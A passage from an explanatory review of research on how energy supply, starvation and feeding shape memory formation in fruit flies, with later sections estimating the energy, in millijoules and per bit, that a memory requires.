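Later evidence fits this explanation poorly. In *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila*, Meschi, Duquenoy and colleagues (2024) trained flies that had gone 24 hours without food by pairing a smell with shocks. Immediately afterwards, the hungry flies avoided the smell slightly more than fed flies. This difference was still present three hours later but gone by the next day. The effect seems specific to hunger, because water-deprived flies didn't show it and three hours of eating before training removed it.

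Recordings from MP1 help explain how a fly can learn well while the neuron is quiet. Hungry flies released less dopamine from MP1 than fed flies when nothing was happening, but more in response to a shock. The stronger response depends on adipokinetic hormone, which signals low blood sugar and is roughly the fly's equivalent of glucagon in mammals. Flies that lacked the hormone or its receptor were worse at learning about shocks even when fed, and hunger did not improve their learning.

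A starving fly still learns about danger but gives up one way of storing what it has learned. The flies that Plaçais and Preat starved still avoided the smell paired with shock a day later. If starvation reduced a fly's interest in danger, it would be expected to weaken learning from the start, but Meschi and colleagues found that it did not.

### Memories of food need hunger and calories

Flies treat sugar in almost the opposite way. A fly has to be hungry to form a lasting memory that a smell predicts sugar, but until recently it was unclear whether sated flies learn nothing or don't act on what they have learned. *Only hungry flies learn odor-sugar association*, a dataset that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes the two. The experimenter starved only some of the flies before training, let them all eat afterwards, and then starved them all before the test. Two days after training,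 the flies that had been sated during it showed no memory, although they were as hungry as the others at the test.

A shortage of energy can't explain that result, since the sated fly has the most energy available. It forms no memory, presumably because food is worth little to it when it is full.

The food also has to be nutritious for flies to form long-term memories. Arabinose and xylose taste sweet to flies but give them no energy. According to *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* (2016), training with either sugar produces only short-term memory. If the experimenter adds sorbitol, which is nutritious but has no taste, the flies form long-term memory.

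Plaçais and Preat used this to explain why starvation stops aversive LTM but not the memory of food. In nature, a fly learns about food when it has just found some. They assume that the meal supplies much more energy than the memory uses, so forming the memory is safe. A shock brings no energy, so a starving fly that stores a memory of it has to draw on reserves it needs to survive.

### Does the meal pay for the memory?

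Experiments show that the energy has to get into the fly's body but can arrive after the lesson, which supports this explanation. In *Ingestion of artificial sweeteners leads to caloric frustration memory in Drosophila*, Musso, Lampin-Saint-Amaux and colleagues (2017) describe their laboratory's work with L-glucose, a mirror image of ordinary glucose that tastes much the same but provides no energy. Flies taught with L-glucose form short-term memory but not LTM, unless they receive a source of energy within five hours of the sweet taste. Ordinary glucose also fails to produce LTM if a drug stops it from passing from the gut into the blood.

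The dopamine neurons also respond to energy. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* reports that about 30 minutes after a lesson with sugar, the waves in MP1 are faster and more regular if the sugar was nutritious than if it had no calories. So MP1 seems to affect both aversive and food memories, and its activity follows the energy supply in both cases.

All of this could also be explained if the fly uses calories to judge what is worth remembering. Sweet things without calories aren't worth finding again, so forgetting them would benefit a fly even if memory took no energy. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases in which the energy and the value of the memory vary independently.

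Starved flies form long-term memories of a smell linked with shocks if they eat sugar just before spaced training, and they appear to do so if they can eat afterwards. A meal doesn't make the smell any more dangerous, so this favours an effect of the energy supply itself over the idea that calories only signal which smells are worth remembering. The meal may also matter by making the fly likely to live long enough to use the memory, which is a different benefit from supplying the energy to form it.

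However, a hungry fly can form a lasting memory without a meal if the right neurons are activated artificially. *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* (2015) describes an experiment that paired a smell with heat-driven activity in the dopamine neurons that normally respond to sugar. Hungry flies formed a lasting memory of the smell even though they received no sugar.

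In the same experiments, activating these neurons in well-fed flies produced no lasting memory in three of the four fly lines tested, even when the flies went without food for 24 hours after the lesson. In the fourth line, well-fed flies did remember. Hunger therefore affects which reward memories last even when no food arrives, and energy from the reward cannot explain this effect.

The idea that a meal replaces the energy used to remember it explains why hungry flies can safely form food memories in nature better than it describes what happens inside each fly. In the wild, the neurons that signal nutritious food are active only when the fly has eaten some, so a fly that responds to the signal will nearly always have the energy. A direct test would be to give hungry flies an artificial memory of food without a meal. If replacing the energy matters, they should die sooner, as the flies forced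 to remember shocks did.

Musso and colleagues let starved flies feed for one minute on L-glucose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and a day later trained them to associate a smell with the same sugar. These flies learned the association less well than flies that had not tasted L-glucose before, as though they had learned that the sugar was worthless. Cycloheximide did not prevent this effect, so a hungry fly can learn something useful that lasts a day without the new protein that LTM needs. Chilling the flies erased the effect, so it isn't ARM either.

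### Sugar before a lesson in fly larvae

Experiments on fly larvae can test whether extra energy, rather than relief from hunger, brings on the kind of memory that uses more energy. Larvae have little use for lasting memories, since metamorphosis rebuilds their brains. When they learn that a smell goes with very salty food, they normally form a larval version of ARM. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases in Drosophila* describes an experiment in which some larvae fed on sucrose for an hour before three lessons without rests, while others got only tap water.

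Both groups remembered equally well shortly after the lessons. But chilling now erased the memory of the larvae that had eaten sugar, so they had not formed ARM. Five hours later they still remembered, but those given cycloheximide beforehand remembered nothing. The sugar had led them to form a memory that depended on new protein, which three spaced lessons without sugar did not do.

In the same study, neither an hour of eating yeast nor a whole day on high-calorie food suppressed ARM, so the experimenters think that sugar suppresses it through a fast, specific mechanism and not by raising the larvae's total energy intake. The mechanism needs insulin receptors in the mushroom bodies. Larvae with faulty receptors there kept forming ARM after eating sugar, and larvae with permanently active receptors stopped forming it without any sugar.

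Insulin therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. More insulin signalling leads to protein-dependent memory in larvae, whereas less signalling did so after a single lesson in the adult flies of Hirano's group. The difference may come from the flies' age, the lessons, or the kind of memory, since CRTC is active only when insulin signalling is low and ordinary LTM does not need CRTC. Other work found that adult flies need the insulin receptor for ordinary aversive LTM. So a given level of insulin does not mean that every fly has enough energy for memory.

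### Energy reserves and memories of food

A meal changes a fly's blood sugar within minutes, while its energy reserves change over hours. Flies store carbohydrate as glycogen, mainly in the muscles and the fat body, an organ with many of the functions of a liver. In *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply*, Berger, Fraatz and colleagues (2024) asked how these reserves affect what a fly remembers about food.

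Male flies went without food for either 16 or 40 hours, then had one lesson with sugar. Those starved for 16 hours remembered the lesson for up to three hours, and chilling, which anaesthetises flies, erased the memory. Those starved for 40 hours still remembered it six hours later, and chilling them two hours after the lesson did not erase the memory. Even the longer starvation did not produce memories that lasted a day.

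After 16 hours without food, flies that cannot make octopamine, a transmitter related to noradrenaline, had no memory right after the lesson, but one appeared by six hours and was still there at 24. Berger and colleagues identify it as long-term memory, partly because it disappeared when they silenced dopamine neurons that long-term memory for food depends on. Octopamine seems to prevent this memory in normal flies. Giving the mutants octopamine after the lesson abolished the memory, and blocking its receptors in normal flies made them remember at six hours.

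The mutants also had more glycogen than normal flies, even after 40 hours without food. The researchers propose that insulin receptors on octopamine neurons signal the level of the body's energy reserves to the brain. When reserves are large, they suggest, the response to a reward is weaker and octopamine suppresses long-term memory, even though these flies have the most energy available to form it.

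The evidence that glycogen itself determines the type of memory is weaker than the evidence that it affects memory strength. When the researchers lowered glycogen in the muscles of normal flies, the flies remembered better two minutes after training. Changing it in the fat body alone had no effect, and raising it in both tissues made memory worse. These experiments measured only short-term memory. The evidence for a change in type comes from comparing long and short starvation and from the mutants, which differ from normal flies in more than their glycogen.

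The normal flies in this study also forgot sooner than expected, since Krashes and Waddell's flies remembered a single training session with sugar for days. Differences in fly strain or training may explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the claim that octopamine normally prevents LTM for food may hold only for flies and training like those in this study.

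## How energy supply triggers memory consolidation in the fly brain

The experiments on hungry flies show that food affects which memories a fly forms, but not what energy does in the brain after training. In *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body is the trigger for long-term memory*, Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017) reported that neurons in the mushroom bodies burn more fuel soon after spaced training, and argued that this rise starts LTM formation. They were claiming more than that LTM formation uses energy, which could by itself explain why a fly short of fuel fails to form LTM.

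### Flies eat more sugar after spaced training

The researchers first tested the flies' appetite. They gave well-fed female flies either five spaced lessons or the same odours and shocks separated in time so that the flies would not associate them. They then measured how much of a 5% sugar solution the flies took in. In one test, they dyed the solution, ground up the flies in groups of five after an hour, and measured the colour. In the other, each fly drank from a fine glass tube, and the researchers read the level of the solution.

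Trained flies took in about twice as much sugar as the controls in both tests. In the glass-tube test, with about 110 flies per group, the whole difference arose in the first four hours, and the two groups drank similar amounts from then until the next day. Massed training produced no increase in either test. The glass-tube test of massed training used only about 32 flies per group, so it alone could have missed a modest effect.

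Thirst is unlikely to explain why the trained flies ate more. The flies in the tubes had unlimited water, and when the researchers left the sugar out of the dyed solution, trained flies drank no more of it than controls. Extra movement doesn't explain it either, because the trained flies were no more active than the controls in the four hours after training.

### Measuring fuel use in mushroom body neurons

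Cells split glucose into pyruvate, which enters the mitochondria, the compartments that use oxygen to make most of a neuron's ATP. Plaçais and colleagues bred flies whose mushroom body neurons made a fluorescent sensor of pyruvate. To measure how fast the neurons were using pyruvate, they added sodium azide, a poison that stops mitochondria from taking up pyruvate, and timed how fast pyruvate accumulated. The faster it accumulated, the more the mitochondria must have been using just before the poison arrived. Measuring the pyruvate level alone would not have been enough, because the level can stay constant while more flows in and out.

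In the first few hours after spaced training, pyruvate accumulated much faster than after massed training or the unpaired control. In those two groups, the rate was similar to that in untrained flies. Spaced training did not raise the rate in two other parts of the brain, so the whole brain had not become more active.

Poisoning the mitochondria complicates the method, because the cell splits glucose faster to compensate, and that would also add pyruvate. With a glucose sensor, the researchers found that the poison sped up glucose use equally in trained and control flies. The extra pyruvate must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably from the glia, the cells that surround and supply neurons.

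Later work from the same laboratory supports a role for glia. *Diverting glial glycolytic flux towards neurons* reports that after a fly learns that a cue predicts danger, a stress hormone briefly stops glia from using pyruvate to build other molecules, which leaves more of it for the neurons. Forming a memory may therefore use some fuel that the brain would otherwise have used for something else. Measurements of an animal's total energy use would not detect this diverted fuel, even if the neurons were using much more.

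### The dopamine signal behind the rise

Starvation weakens the slow waves of activity in the dopamine neurons MP1 and MV1, and these waves seemed a likely cause of the rise. When Plaçais and colleagues blocked the output of MP1 for three hours right after spaced training, the flies had poorer long-term memory the next day. Blocking it after massed training made no difference. They then used heat to activate a small set of dopamine neurons, including MP1, in untrained flies. Within minutes, the mushroom body neurons were using more pyruvate.

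Mushroom body neurons detect dopamine with several receptors. One, dDA1, registers the shock during a lesson, and flies need it for every kind of aversive memory. Activating MP1 still raised the neurons' fuel use when they had less dDA1. When they had less of another receptor, DAMB (also known as Dop1R2), neither MP1 activity nor spaced training raised fuel use. These flies also did not eat extra sugar after spaced training and formed poor LTM, though their memory after massed training was normal. Dopamine therefore seems to signal the shock through dDA1 and raise the fuel use that LTM needs through DAMB.

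### Whether extra fuel use is enough to produce LTM

Pyruvate enters the mitochondrial pathway through a group of enzymes, the pyruvate dehydrogenase complex. An enzyme called PDP switches the complex on, and another, PDK, switches it off. The researchers could lower fuel use in the mushroom bodies of adult flies by reducing PDP there, or raise it by reducing PDK, without manipulating the dopamine neurons.

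When the neurons had less PDP, or less of the complex itself, they used less pyruvate and the flies formed poor long-term memory after spaced training. Memory after massed training did not change. These results are the evidence that long-term memory requires the rise in fuel use.

With less PDK, the neurons constantly used more pyruvate. LTM normally takes at least five spaced lessons, but after only two, these flies remembered better the next day than controls did. Cycloheximide removed the gain, so the added memory was LTM. Giving normal flies two spaced lessons and briefly activating MP1 between them had the same effect. Plaçais and colleagues concluded that increased energy metabolism is "not only necessary, but also sufficient" for LTM.

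Higher fuel use is not always sufficient to trigger consolidation. Flies with less PDK remembered no better than other flies after massed training, although their neurons were using extra fuel throughout and five massed lessons include many more shocks than two spaced ones. The rests between lessons must therefore contribute something besides higher fuel use.

The researchers also reasoned that if energy only supported LTM, adding more would not help flies given too few lessons. That assumes the flies had enough energy to begin with. Two lessons might start storing a memory but leave the neurons without enough fuel to finish. Extra fuel would then help by removing a shortage, and need not act as a signal. The experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, and Plaçais and colleagues had not identified what in the neuron responds to the higher fuel use.

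Extra fuel use did not improve memory after the full five spaced lessons, which does suggest a switch. The rise in energy seems to affect whether LTM forms and not how strong it is.

### Letm1 and memory after a single lesson

When a neuron fires, calcium enters its mitochondria and activates PDP, so the mitochondria use more pyruvate just when the neuron needs more ATP. They slow down again once the calcium has left. In *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species* (2026), Vishwanath, Comyn and colleagues from the Paris Brain Institute, Plaçais and Preat's laboratory and several other groups identified a protein, Letm1, that carries the calcium out, and tested the effects of reducing Letm1.

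In cultured rat neurons, cutting Letm1 by about 70% made calcium leave the mitochondria about three times more slowly. ATP at the synapses was about 2.6 millimolar, twice the normal 1.3. The difference disappeared when a drug stopped the neurons from firing, which suggests the extra ATP came from mitochondria that kept working after each burst of activity.

The group then reduced Letm1 in the α/β neurons, a class of mushroom body neurons involved in longer-lasting memory. In normal flies, fuel use in these neurons rises after a single lesson and returns to its usual level by three hours, but after five spaced lessons it stays raised for up to eight hours. In flies with less Letm1, fuel use was still about 75% higher than in unpaired controls three hours after a single lesson. The next day these flies remembered the lesson, unlike normal flies.

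The added memory disappeared when the researchers also reduced PDP. The 2017 study found that memory after massed training does not need PDP, so the added memory was probably LTM. Reducing Letm1 did not change memory three hours after the lesson or LTM after five spaced lessons. This matches the earlier finding that extra fuel use reduces the training a fly needs without improving memory after full training.

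Vishwanath and colleagues also injected a virus into the hippocampus of mice to cut Letm1 by about 80%. The mice learned to associate a smell with something unpleasant. Those with less Letm1 remembered as well as controls at an early test, but only they still remembered at the long-term test. The experiment was small, with eight mice in each group, and the p-value was 0.03.

The extra energy may not have acted directly on memory. Cultured neurons with less Letm1 also had more, smaller synapses, and the mice had lived with less Letm1 for weeks before training. Their neurons might have stored memories more easily because their synapses were already different. Reducing PDP1, the form of PDP in most neurons, also reversed the change in synapses, so this test can't show which explanation is correct.

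It is puzzling that animals have so much Letm1 if having less improves memory. One possibility is that remembering every single event is not worth the energy, or fills the brain with associations that will not recur. The study did not test whether having less Letm1 harmed the flies or mice in other ways, for instance when food was short.

### An imaging study with a different method

All the fly measurements so far rely on sensor proteins added to the neurons. Roussel, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo autofluorescence lifetime imaging of spatial metabolic heterogeneities and learning-induced changes*, instead used NADH, a molecule that neurons already contain. NADH carries electrons from fuel to the machinery that makes ATP, and it glows under a laser. The glow fades faster when NADH is free than when it is attached to a protein. A large share of free NADH usually means a cell relies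 more on splitting glucose and less on its mitochondria.

The researchers gave flies one lesson and looked at the part of the mushroom bodies that contains the neurons' cell bodies. They found no change across the region as a whole. When they looked at classes of neuron separately, the free share around α/β neurons was 71.8% in trained flies and 73.5% in unpaired controls, which suggests a small shift towards mitochondria. They found no difference around γ neurons, which hold the earliest memory of a lesson.

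This agrees with the 2017 result in direction, but it is weak evidence. The p-value for the α/β neurons was 0.0499, which would not stay below 0.05 after correcting for the two classes of neuron tested, and the researchers call for further work to confirm that the shift exists. When they reduced an enzyme that neurons need to turn alanine from glia into pyruvate, the effect of the lesson disappeared, and the free share was about 68–69% whether or not the flies had learned. But reducing the enzyme changed the neurons more than the lesson did, so the missing effect is hard to interpret.

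The study also does not test the claim about long-term memory, since one lesson does not normally produce it. Its results are better compared with the brief rise in pyruvate use that follows a single lesson. If the 2017 account is right, spaced training should give a larger and longer shift, and researchers could look for this with the same method.

Preat and Plaçais co-wrote this study and nearly all the others on how fly neurons fuel memory, so independent evidence would be valuable. The results are consistent, which is encouraging, but many of them depend on the same fly strains, training machines and ways of measuring fuel.

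### Ketone bodies in starving flies

Memory after massed training does not depend on pyruvate entering the mitochondria, and for some years it was unclear what fuelled it or whether it needed extra fuel. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022) provided the first answer in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory under starvation*. They starved flies for 16 hours, gave them massed training, and kept them without food until the test the next day.

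During starvation, mammals turn fat into small molecules called ketone bodies, which the brain can burn when glucose is scarce. Silva and colleagues reduced the amount of an enzyme that flies' mushroom body neurons need to burn ketone bodies. This made starved flies remember their lessons much worse, but fed flies remembered normally, whether their lessons had been massed or spaced.

The ketone bodies come from cortex glia, which wrap around the cell bodies of neurons and store fat in droplets. To make ketone bodies, these glia must break down the fat, bring the resulting fatty acids into their mitochondria and convert them. Blocking any of these three steps in cortex glia impaired the starved flies' memory, and the droplets grew larger, as expected if the glia could no longer use the fat. Separate transport proteins carry the ketone bodies out of the glia and into the neurons.

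The supply also responds to the fly's energy state. The enzyme AMPK becomes active when a cell's ATP runs low. In the glia of starved flies, it increased production of two of the proteins that release and process the fat, and it was needed to export ketone bodies. Without it, only hungry flies lost the memory.

Silva and colleagues found the same dependence on ketone bodies after spaced training, which produces no LTM in starved flies. The memory a starving fly still has the next day therefore also requires fuel, which comes from fat stored in the brain that few other organs draw on.

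### Fatty acids after massed training

In fed flies, neurons fuel memory after massed training with fatty acids and do not need ketone bodies. Neuroscientists have generally held that neurons run on glucose and its products, and that mainly glia burn fatty acids in the brain. In *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila*, Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues (2025) reduced, one at a time, three proteins that mushroom body neurons use to take fatty acids into their mitochondria and break them down. Each time, fed flies had poorer memory after massed training but normal memory after spaced training.

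The researchers also measured ATP directly, with a sensor in the neurons. They poisoned the mitochondria and measured how fast ATP fell, which indicates how fast the neurons had been using it. ATP fell faster after massed training than after the unpaired control, but training made no difference when the neurons could not break down fatty acids. The fat again came from cortex glia, but this time the glia packaged it into particles that the neurons took up whole.

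| State of the fly | Training | Fuel that mushroom body neurons need for next-day memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Spaced | Pyruvate, partly from glia |
| Fed | Massed | Fatty acids made by cortex glia |
| Starved | Massed or spaced | Ketone bodies made by cortex glia |

Massed training also made large mitochondria more common in the neurons' cell bodies. Pavlowsky and colleagues produced a similar change by reducing Drp1, a protein that helps mitochondria divide. This raised ATP use even without training and improved memory after massed training. It worsened memory after spaced training, probably because larger mitochondria move less easily along the neuron and LTM depends on that movement.

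Extra energy can also improve memory after massed training. Flies given all five lessons still remembered better with more ATP, whereas extra fuel improved LTM only when flies received too few lessons.

### Whether memory without new protein is nearly free

Forming ARM takes energy. Pavlowsky and colleagues found that the neurons used more ATP after massed training, and that the memory was impaired when they could not. The amount of energy appears small, because ARM needs no new protein and massed training did not measurably shorten flies' lives, make them eat more or raise their pyruvate use.

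The cost could still be small. The sensor measures how fast ATP falls compared with control flies, but not how many ATP molecules the neurons use, and the fly has only about 2,000 mushroom body neurons on each side of its brain. A modest rise in those cells' energy use could easily go undetected in a survival test, and burning fat already stored in the brain might not make a fly eat more.

The two kinds of memory are harder to rank by energy use than they seemed. ATP use in the cell bodies of mushroom body neurons rose after massed training but not after spaced training. By that measure alone, ARM would use more energy. The higher pyruvate use after spaced training appeared in the neurons' axons, the long fibres that carry their output, so the two measurements differ in both location and fuel. A fair comparison would have to track all the fuel that whole neurons use over the same hours.

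The survival tests still suggest that LTM uses more energy than the other kind of memory. But Plaçais and Preat's experiment probably compared flies forming LTM with flies forming a memory fuelled by ketone bodies. If so, the 30% shorter survival reflects the extra energy LTM required, not the total.

### A sugar sensor that spaced training switches back on

In the 2017 study, flies with faulty *crammer* or *debra* genes, which form poor LTM, still ate more after spaced training, as normal flies do. Flies that had learned nothing also ate more when the researchers raised fuel use in their mushroom bodies by reducing PDK, and less when they lowered it by reducing the pyruvate dehydrogenase complex. The increased appetite therefore follows from the early rise in fuel use, whether or not the fly goes on to store a memory. Plaçais and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the flies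 used the extra sugar for.

Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026) proposed an answer in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*. The fly brain contains neurons that respond to fructose, a sugar that appears in the body after a meal of carbohydrates. In a hungry fly, these neurons encourage feeding. In a full fly, other neurons inhibit them, so they no longer respond to sugar.

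Francés and colleagues trained flies that had eaten as much as they wanted. Spaced lessons temporarily removed the inhibition of the flies' fructose-sensing neurons, which then behaved as they do in a fasting fly. The flies developed a stronger preference for sugar and ate much more of it. The sugar activated the fructose-sensing neurons, which led to the release of the hormone thyrostimulin, and this triggered consolidation. Hungry flies use the same sensor and hormone when they learn that an odour predicts sugar.

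*When learning makes the Brain Hungry*, an account from ESPCI Paris, where the team works, describes two tests of this sequence. Flies deprived of food at a particular time after the lessons formed weaker long-term memory, and artificially activating the fructose neurons was enough to restore it.

Activating the fructose neurons supplies no energy, so if it restores long-term memory, the flies were missing a signal. They had also eaten freely before training, so they are unlikely to have run out of fuel within a few hours.

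This mechanism may explain why flies that had gone a day without food formed LTM after spaced training only if they could eat afterwards. Without a meal there would be no rise in fructose, and so no thyrostimulin. It might also explain why a 16-hour fast can partly replace repeated lessons in Hirano and colleagues' experiments, since fasting and repetition both make the fructose neurons responsive. The resulting memories differ, though, because the one that forms after a fast depends on a different partner of CREB and fades within four days.

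This mechanism doesn't easily explain how Plaçais and Preat got starved flies to form LTM, apparently without a meal, by activating their dopamine neurons with heat. Perhaps thyrostimulin normally works by keeping those neurons active, so heating the flies made the hormone unnecessary. Blocking thyrostimulin in such flies would test this.

### Extra feeding as a signal

The doubled sugar intake after spaced training may not reflect how much energy goes into the memory. If the sugar serves to activate a sensor, a fly would need to eat enough to make its fructose neurons respond, which could be far more than its mushroom bodies burn. Before the fructose experiments, the natural interpretation was that flies were replacing energy they had just used, and Plaçais and colleagues took the doubled intake as a sign that spaced training has a "dramatic impact on the energy budget of the whole fly".

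The honeybee results fit this reading, since the bees that remembered best did not drink the most and their fuel use did not clearly rise. But this evidence does not rule out that flies use the extra sugar. They presumably burn or store it, and some may well reach the mushroom bodies.

The survival tests and the pyruvate measurements also indicate that forming LTM uses extra energy, so the evidence does not depend on appetite. But estimating the energy used to form a memory from the extra food a fly eats assumes that the fly eats to replace what it used. Testing that assumption would mean comparing the extra sugar a fly eats with the extra fuel it burns over the same hours, ideally in flies whose fructose neurons cannot respond.

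## How many joules a memory takes

Converting a fly's extra meals or lost hours of life into an amount of energy takes several assumptions. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) gives two estimates for a fly that learns to avoid one odour. The first, based on how much more trained flies eat, is about 40 millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule). The second, based on how much sooner they die, is about 110 mJ. A fly uses about 25 mJ an hour just to stay alive.

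### The energy in the extra sugar

The feeding estimate comes from the glass-tube test by Plaçais and colleagues. The flies drank a 5% sucrose solution, and sucrose contains 16.2 kilojoules per gram, so the volume a fly drank gives the energy it took in. On average, the trained flies took in 42 mJ more than the controls, which is about 0.05 microlitres of solution, or a hundredth of the tube's capacity.

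A fly cannot turn all of this into ATP. Girard and colleagues assume it captures 43%, a general figure for glucose metabolism, which leaves about 20 mJ.

The standard deviation among individual flies was 160 mJ, almost four times the average difference. Another comparison in the same study gave an average difference of 19 mJ with a standard deviation of 85 mJ. The average of a large group is more certain than this variation among individuals suggests. If the 160 mJ already combines the variation in both groups, then with about 110 flies per group the standard error is roughly 15 mJ, and the data fit a true average difference anywhere between about 10 and 70 mJ.

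Girard and colleagues note that flies also eat much less than usual during their first few days with the glass tubes, so the test may understate the difference. A more serious problem, discovered after their estimate, is that the extra sugar may serve to activate the fly's fructose sensor rather than replace energy it has used.

### The energy in the lost hours

For the second estimate, Girard and colleagues assume that a fly dies when its energy runs out and that it uses energy at a constant rate until then. They take the shortening of life as 4.5 hours and the rate as 7 microwatts (millionths of a joule per second):

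7 µW × 4.5 hours = 0.000007 J/s × 16,200 s ≈ 0.11 J = 110 mJ

The 7 µW is based on work by Fiorino, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Parallelized, real-time, metabolic-rate measurements from individual Drosophila*. They put single flies in glass tubes with sensitive thermometers and measured the heat the flies gave off while cameras tracked their movement. The rate rises steeply with temperature and depends on the strain of fly. At rest, one common laboratory strain produced 3.0 µW per milligram of body weight and another 7.4 µW. Girard and colleagues put the uncertainty in their 110 mJ at ±100 mJ, so this estimate, too, is compatible with a very small cost.

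Heat output includes the energy that cells lose while making ATP, so the survival estimate should be compared with the 42 mJ of sugar, not the 20 mJ of ATP. The two estimates then differ by a factor of about 2.6, which is close given how uncertain both are.

### Why lost lifetime gives a minimum

A starving fly uses energy more slowly as its reserve shrinks, so an hour of life lost near the end represents less energy than an hour lost at the start. To account for this, Girard and colleagues assume that a fly's rate of energy use depends only on how much reserve it has left. A fly that uses energy to form a memory is then in the same state as an untrained fly that has already starved for some time Δt. The energy the memory took must lie between Δt multiplied by the rate of energy use just after learning and Δt multiplied by the rate just before it.

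Nobody seems to have measured the rate just after learning. Girard and colleagues report that flies on a restricted diet used about 30% less energy in experiments by Fiorino and colleagues. If the same drop applied here, 4.5 hours would correspond to 79–113 mJ.

Flies in the same condition also die at different times. To allow for this, Girard and colleagues use a hazard, the probability that a fly dies in a given period if it has survived until then, and assume that it rises as the energy reserve falls. Let *l* be the average lifetime of an untrained fly once the food has gone, and *h*(0) its hazard at the start. The average lifetime of a trained fly then follows in two steps.

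An untrained fly's average lifetime consists of the first Δt hours, plus its average remaining life if it survives them. Its chance of surviving them is about 1 − *h*(0)Δt, and after that it is in the same state as a trained fly at the start. So, writing *l*′ for the trained fly's average lifetime:

*l* ≈ Δt + [1 − *h*(0)Δt] × *l*′

Rearranging this for a small Δt gives:

*l*′ ≈ *l* − Δt[1 − *h*(0)*l*]

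The preprint has a plus sign where the first minus should be. With this algebra error, the equation would mean that flies live longer after using up energy, but Girard and colleagues' conclusion agrees with the corrected equation.

If starving flies almost never die while their reserve is full, *h*(0) is close to zero and a trained fly dies Δt earlier. If the hazard is the same whatever the reserve, *h*(0)*l* equals 1 and the trained fly lives as long as any other, however much energy it has used. Real flies should fall between these extremes, so they lose at most Δt of lifetime. Multiplying the lost lifetime by the lower rate of energy use therefore gives a minimum for the energy used to form the memory.

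Girard and colleagues put this minimum at roughly 100 mJ, or 79 mJ if energy use drops by 30%. They also simulated 1,000 flies, each starting with 0.6 J, and subtracted 100 mJ from the reserves of those that learned. Average survival fell from 32.3 to 27.6 hours, and the method estimated that learning had used 95 mJ. This tests the method only in a favourable case, because the simulated flies had almost no chance of dying at the start.

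The argument holds only if energy is what links learning to death, so it fails if the flies died of thirst.

### Ten millijoules per bit

Girard and colleagues take 100 mJ as a round figure and divide it by the amount of information the fly stores. The fly needs at least one bit to record whether to avoid the odour. It would need a few more to record how bad the shock was, and more again to record where the lesson took place, but the researchers had seen no evidence that flies store the setting as mammals do. They settle on "some 10 bits", which gives 10 mJ per bit.

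The 10 bits is a guess, and the energy per bit depends on it. A fly that stored 1 bit would use 100 mJ per bit, and one that stored 100 bits would use 1 mJ per bit. Starting from the 20 mJ of ATP instead would divide all these figures by five. Dividing by bits also suggests that a memory with twice the information would take twice the energy, which no experiment has shown. The total is therefore a better guide than the energy per bit, although the energy per bit is needed for a comparison with computer storage, which uses millions of times less.

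### Counting from the synapse

A different approach is to add up the energy used by the molecular processes that change a synapse. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, did this in the rat brain for dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which a neuron receives most of its excitatory signals.

| Process in one spine | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
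| Phosphorylation while the synapse is strengthening | 310,000–910,000 |
| Phosphorylation at rest | 7,500 |
| Moving receptors along the membrane | 8,200 |
| Rebuilding the actin skeleton | 8,000 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing worn-out proteins | 3,700 |

Phosphorylation, in which enzymes attach phosphate groups to proteins, uses far more energy than any other process. Karbowski starts from about 10,000 protein molecules packed behind the receptors of a spine. He assumes that 10% of them become highly active during strengthening, and that each of these has one to three sites that go through about 300 phosphorylation cycles a minute. With one site per protein and one ATP per cycle, this takes 10,000 × 10% × 300 = 300,000 ATP molecules a minute, and the resting proteins add a little more.

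The rate of 300 comes from one very common protein, CaMKII, whose reported rates range from about 60 to 600. Karbowski acknowledges that there are almost no data for the other proteins.

Some smaller items bring the total to between 340,000 and 940,000 ATP molecules a minute. Ordinary signals arriving at the spine once a second use 8.4 million a minute. Changing a synapse therefore takes 4.0–11.2% of the energy it uses for fast excitatory signalling. If 30% of the proteins became active instead of 10%, the share would rise to 12–33%. Karbowski concludes that plasticity uses little energy, perhaps 1–9% of the whole cortex's total.

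### What a new memory adds to the old ones

Karbowski also asked how much extra energy a new memory takes compared with keeping the old ones. In his model, each synapse is either weak or strong, and in either condition it can have several internal states, some of which change much more slowly than others. ATP drives the synapse from one state to the next, and the transitions form loops.

The energy a synapse uses depends on the flows between its states. For each pair of states, Karbowski multiplies the net flow by the logarithm of the ratio between the forward and backward flows, then adds up the results. If the two flows balanced for every pair, the synapse would use no energy, but a living synapse never reaches that balance. It uses energy all the time, even when the animal is learning nothing, and Karbowski treats this baseline as the energy needed to keep every earlier memory.

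To simulate learning, he raised the ATP-driven rates about fiftyfold in synapses that were to strengthen and by less in those that were to weaken, then let the increase fade over about ten minutes. The memory lasted as long as the average change in strength stood out from random variation among ten million synapses. Energy use returned to baseline almost as soon as the stimulation faded, but the memory faded much more slowly. Over the whole life of the memory, the extra energy was usually less than a tenth of the baseline.

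This result covers only early LTP. Karbowski left out the late phase, partly because protein synthesis uses so little energy in his table. But the table gives only the energy needed to replace worn-out proteins, half of which last more than three days, and a growing synapse needs additional protein. By Karbowski's numbers, the proteins behind the receptors contain about ten million amino acids, and adding each one takes four ATP molecules. Building a complete second set would take roughly 40 million ATP molecules, as much as the active phosphorylation uses in 45 minutes to two hours. Protein synthesis may therefore matter more for long-term memory than it does in the model.

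Treating the baseline as energy used to keep old memories is also an interpretation, because a synapse would use that energy whether or not its strength recorded anything useful to the animal.

### Newer estimates

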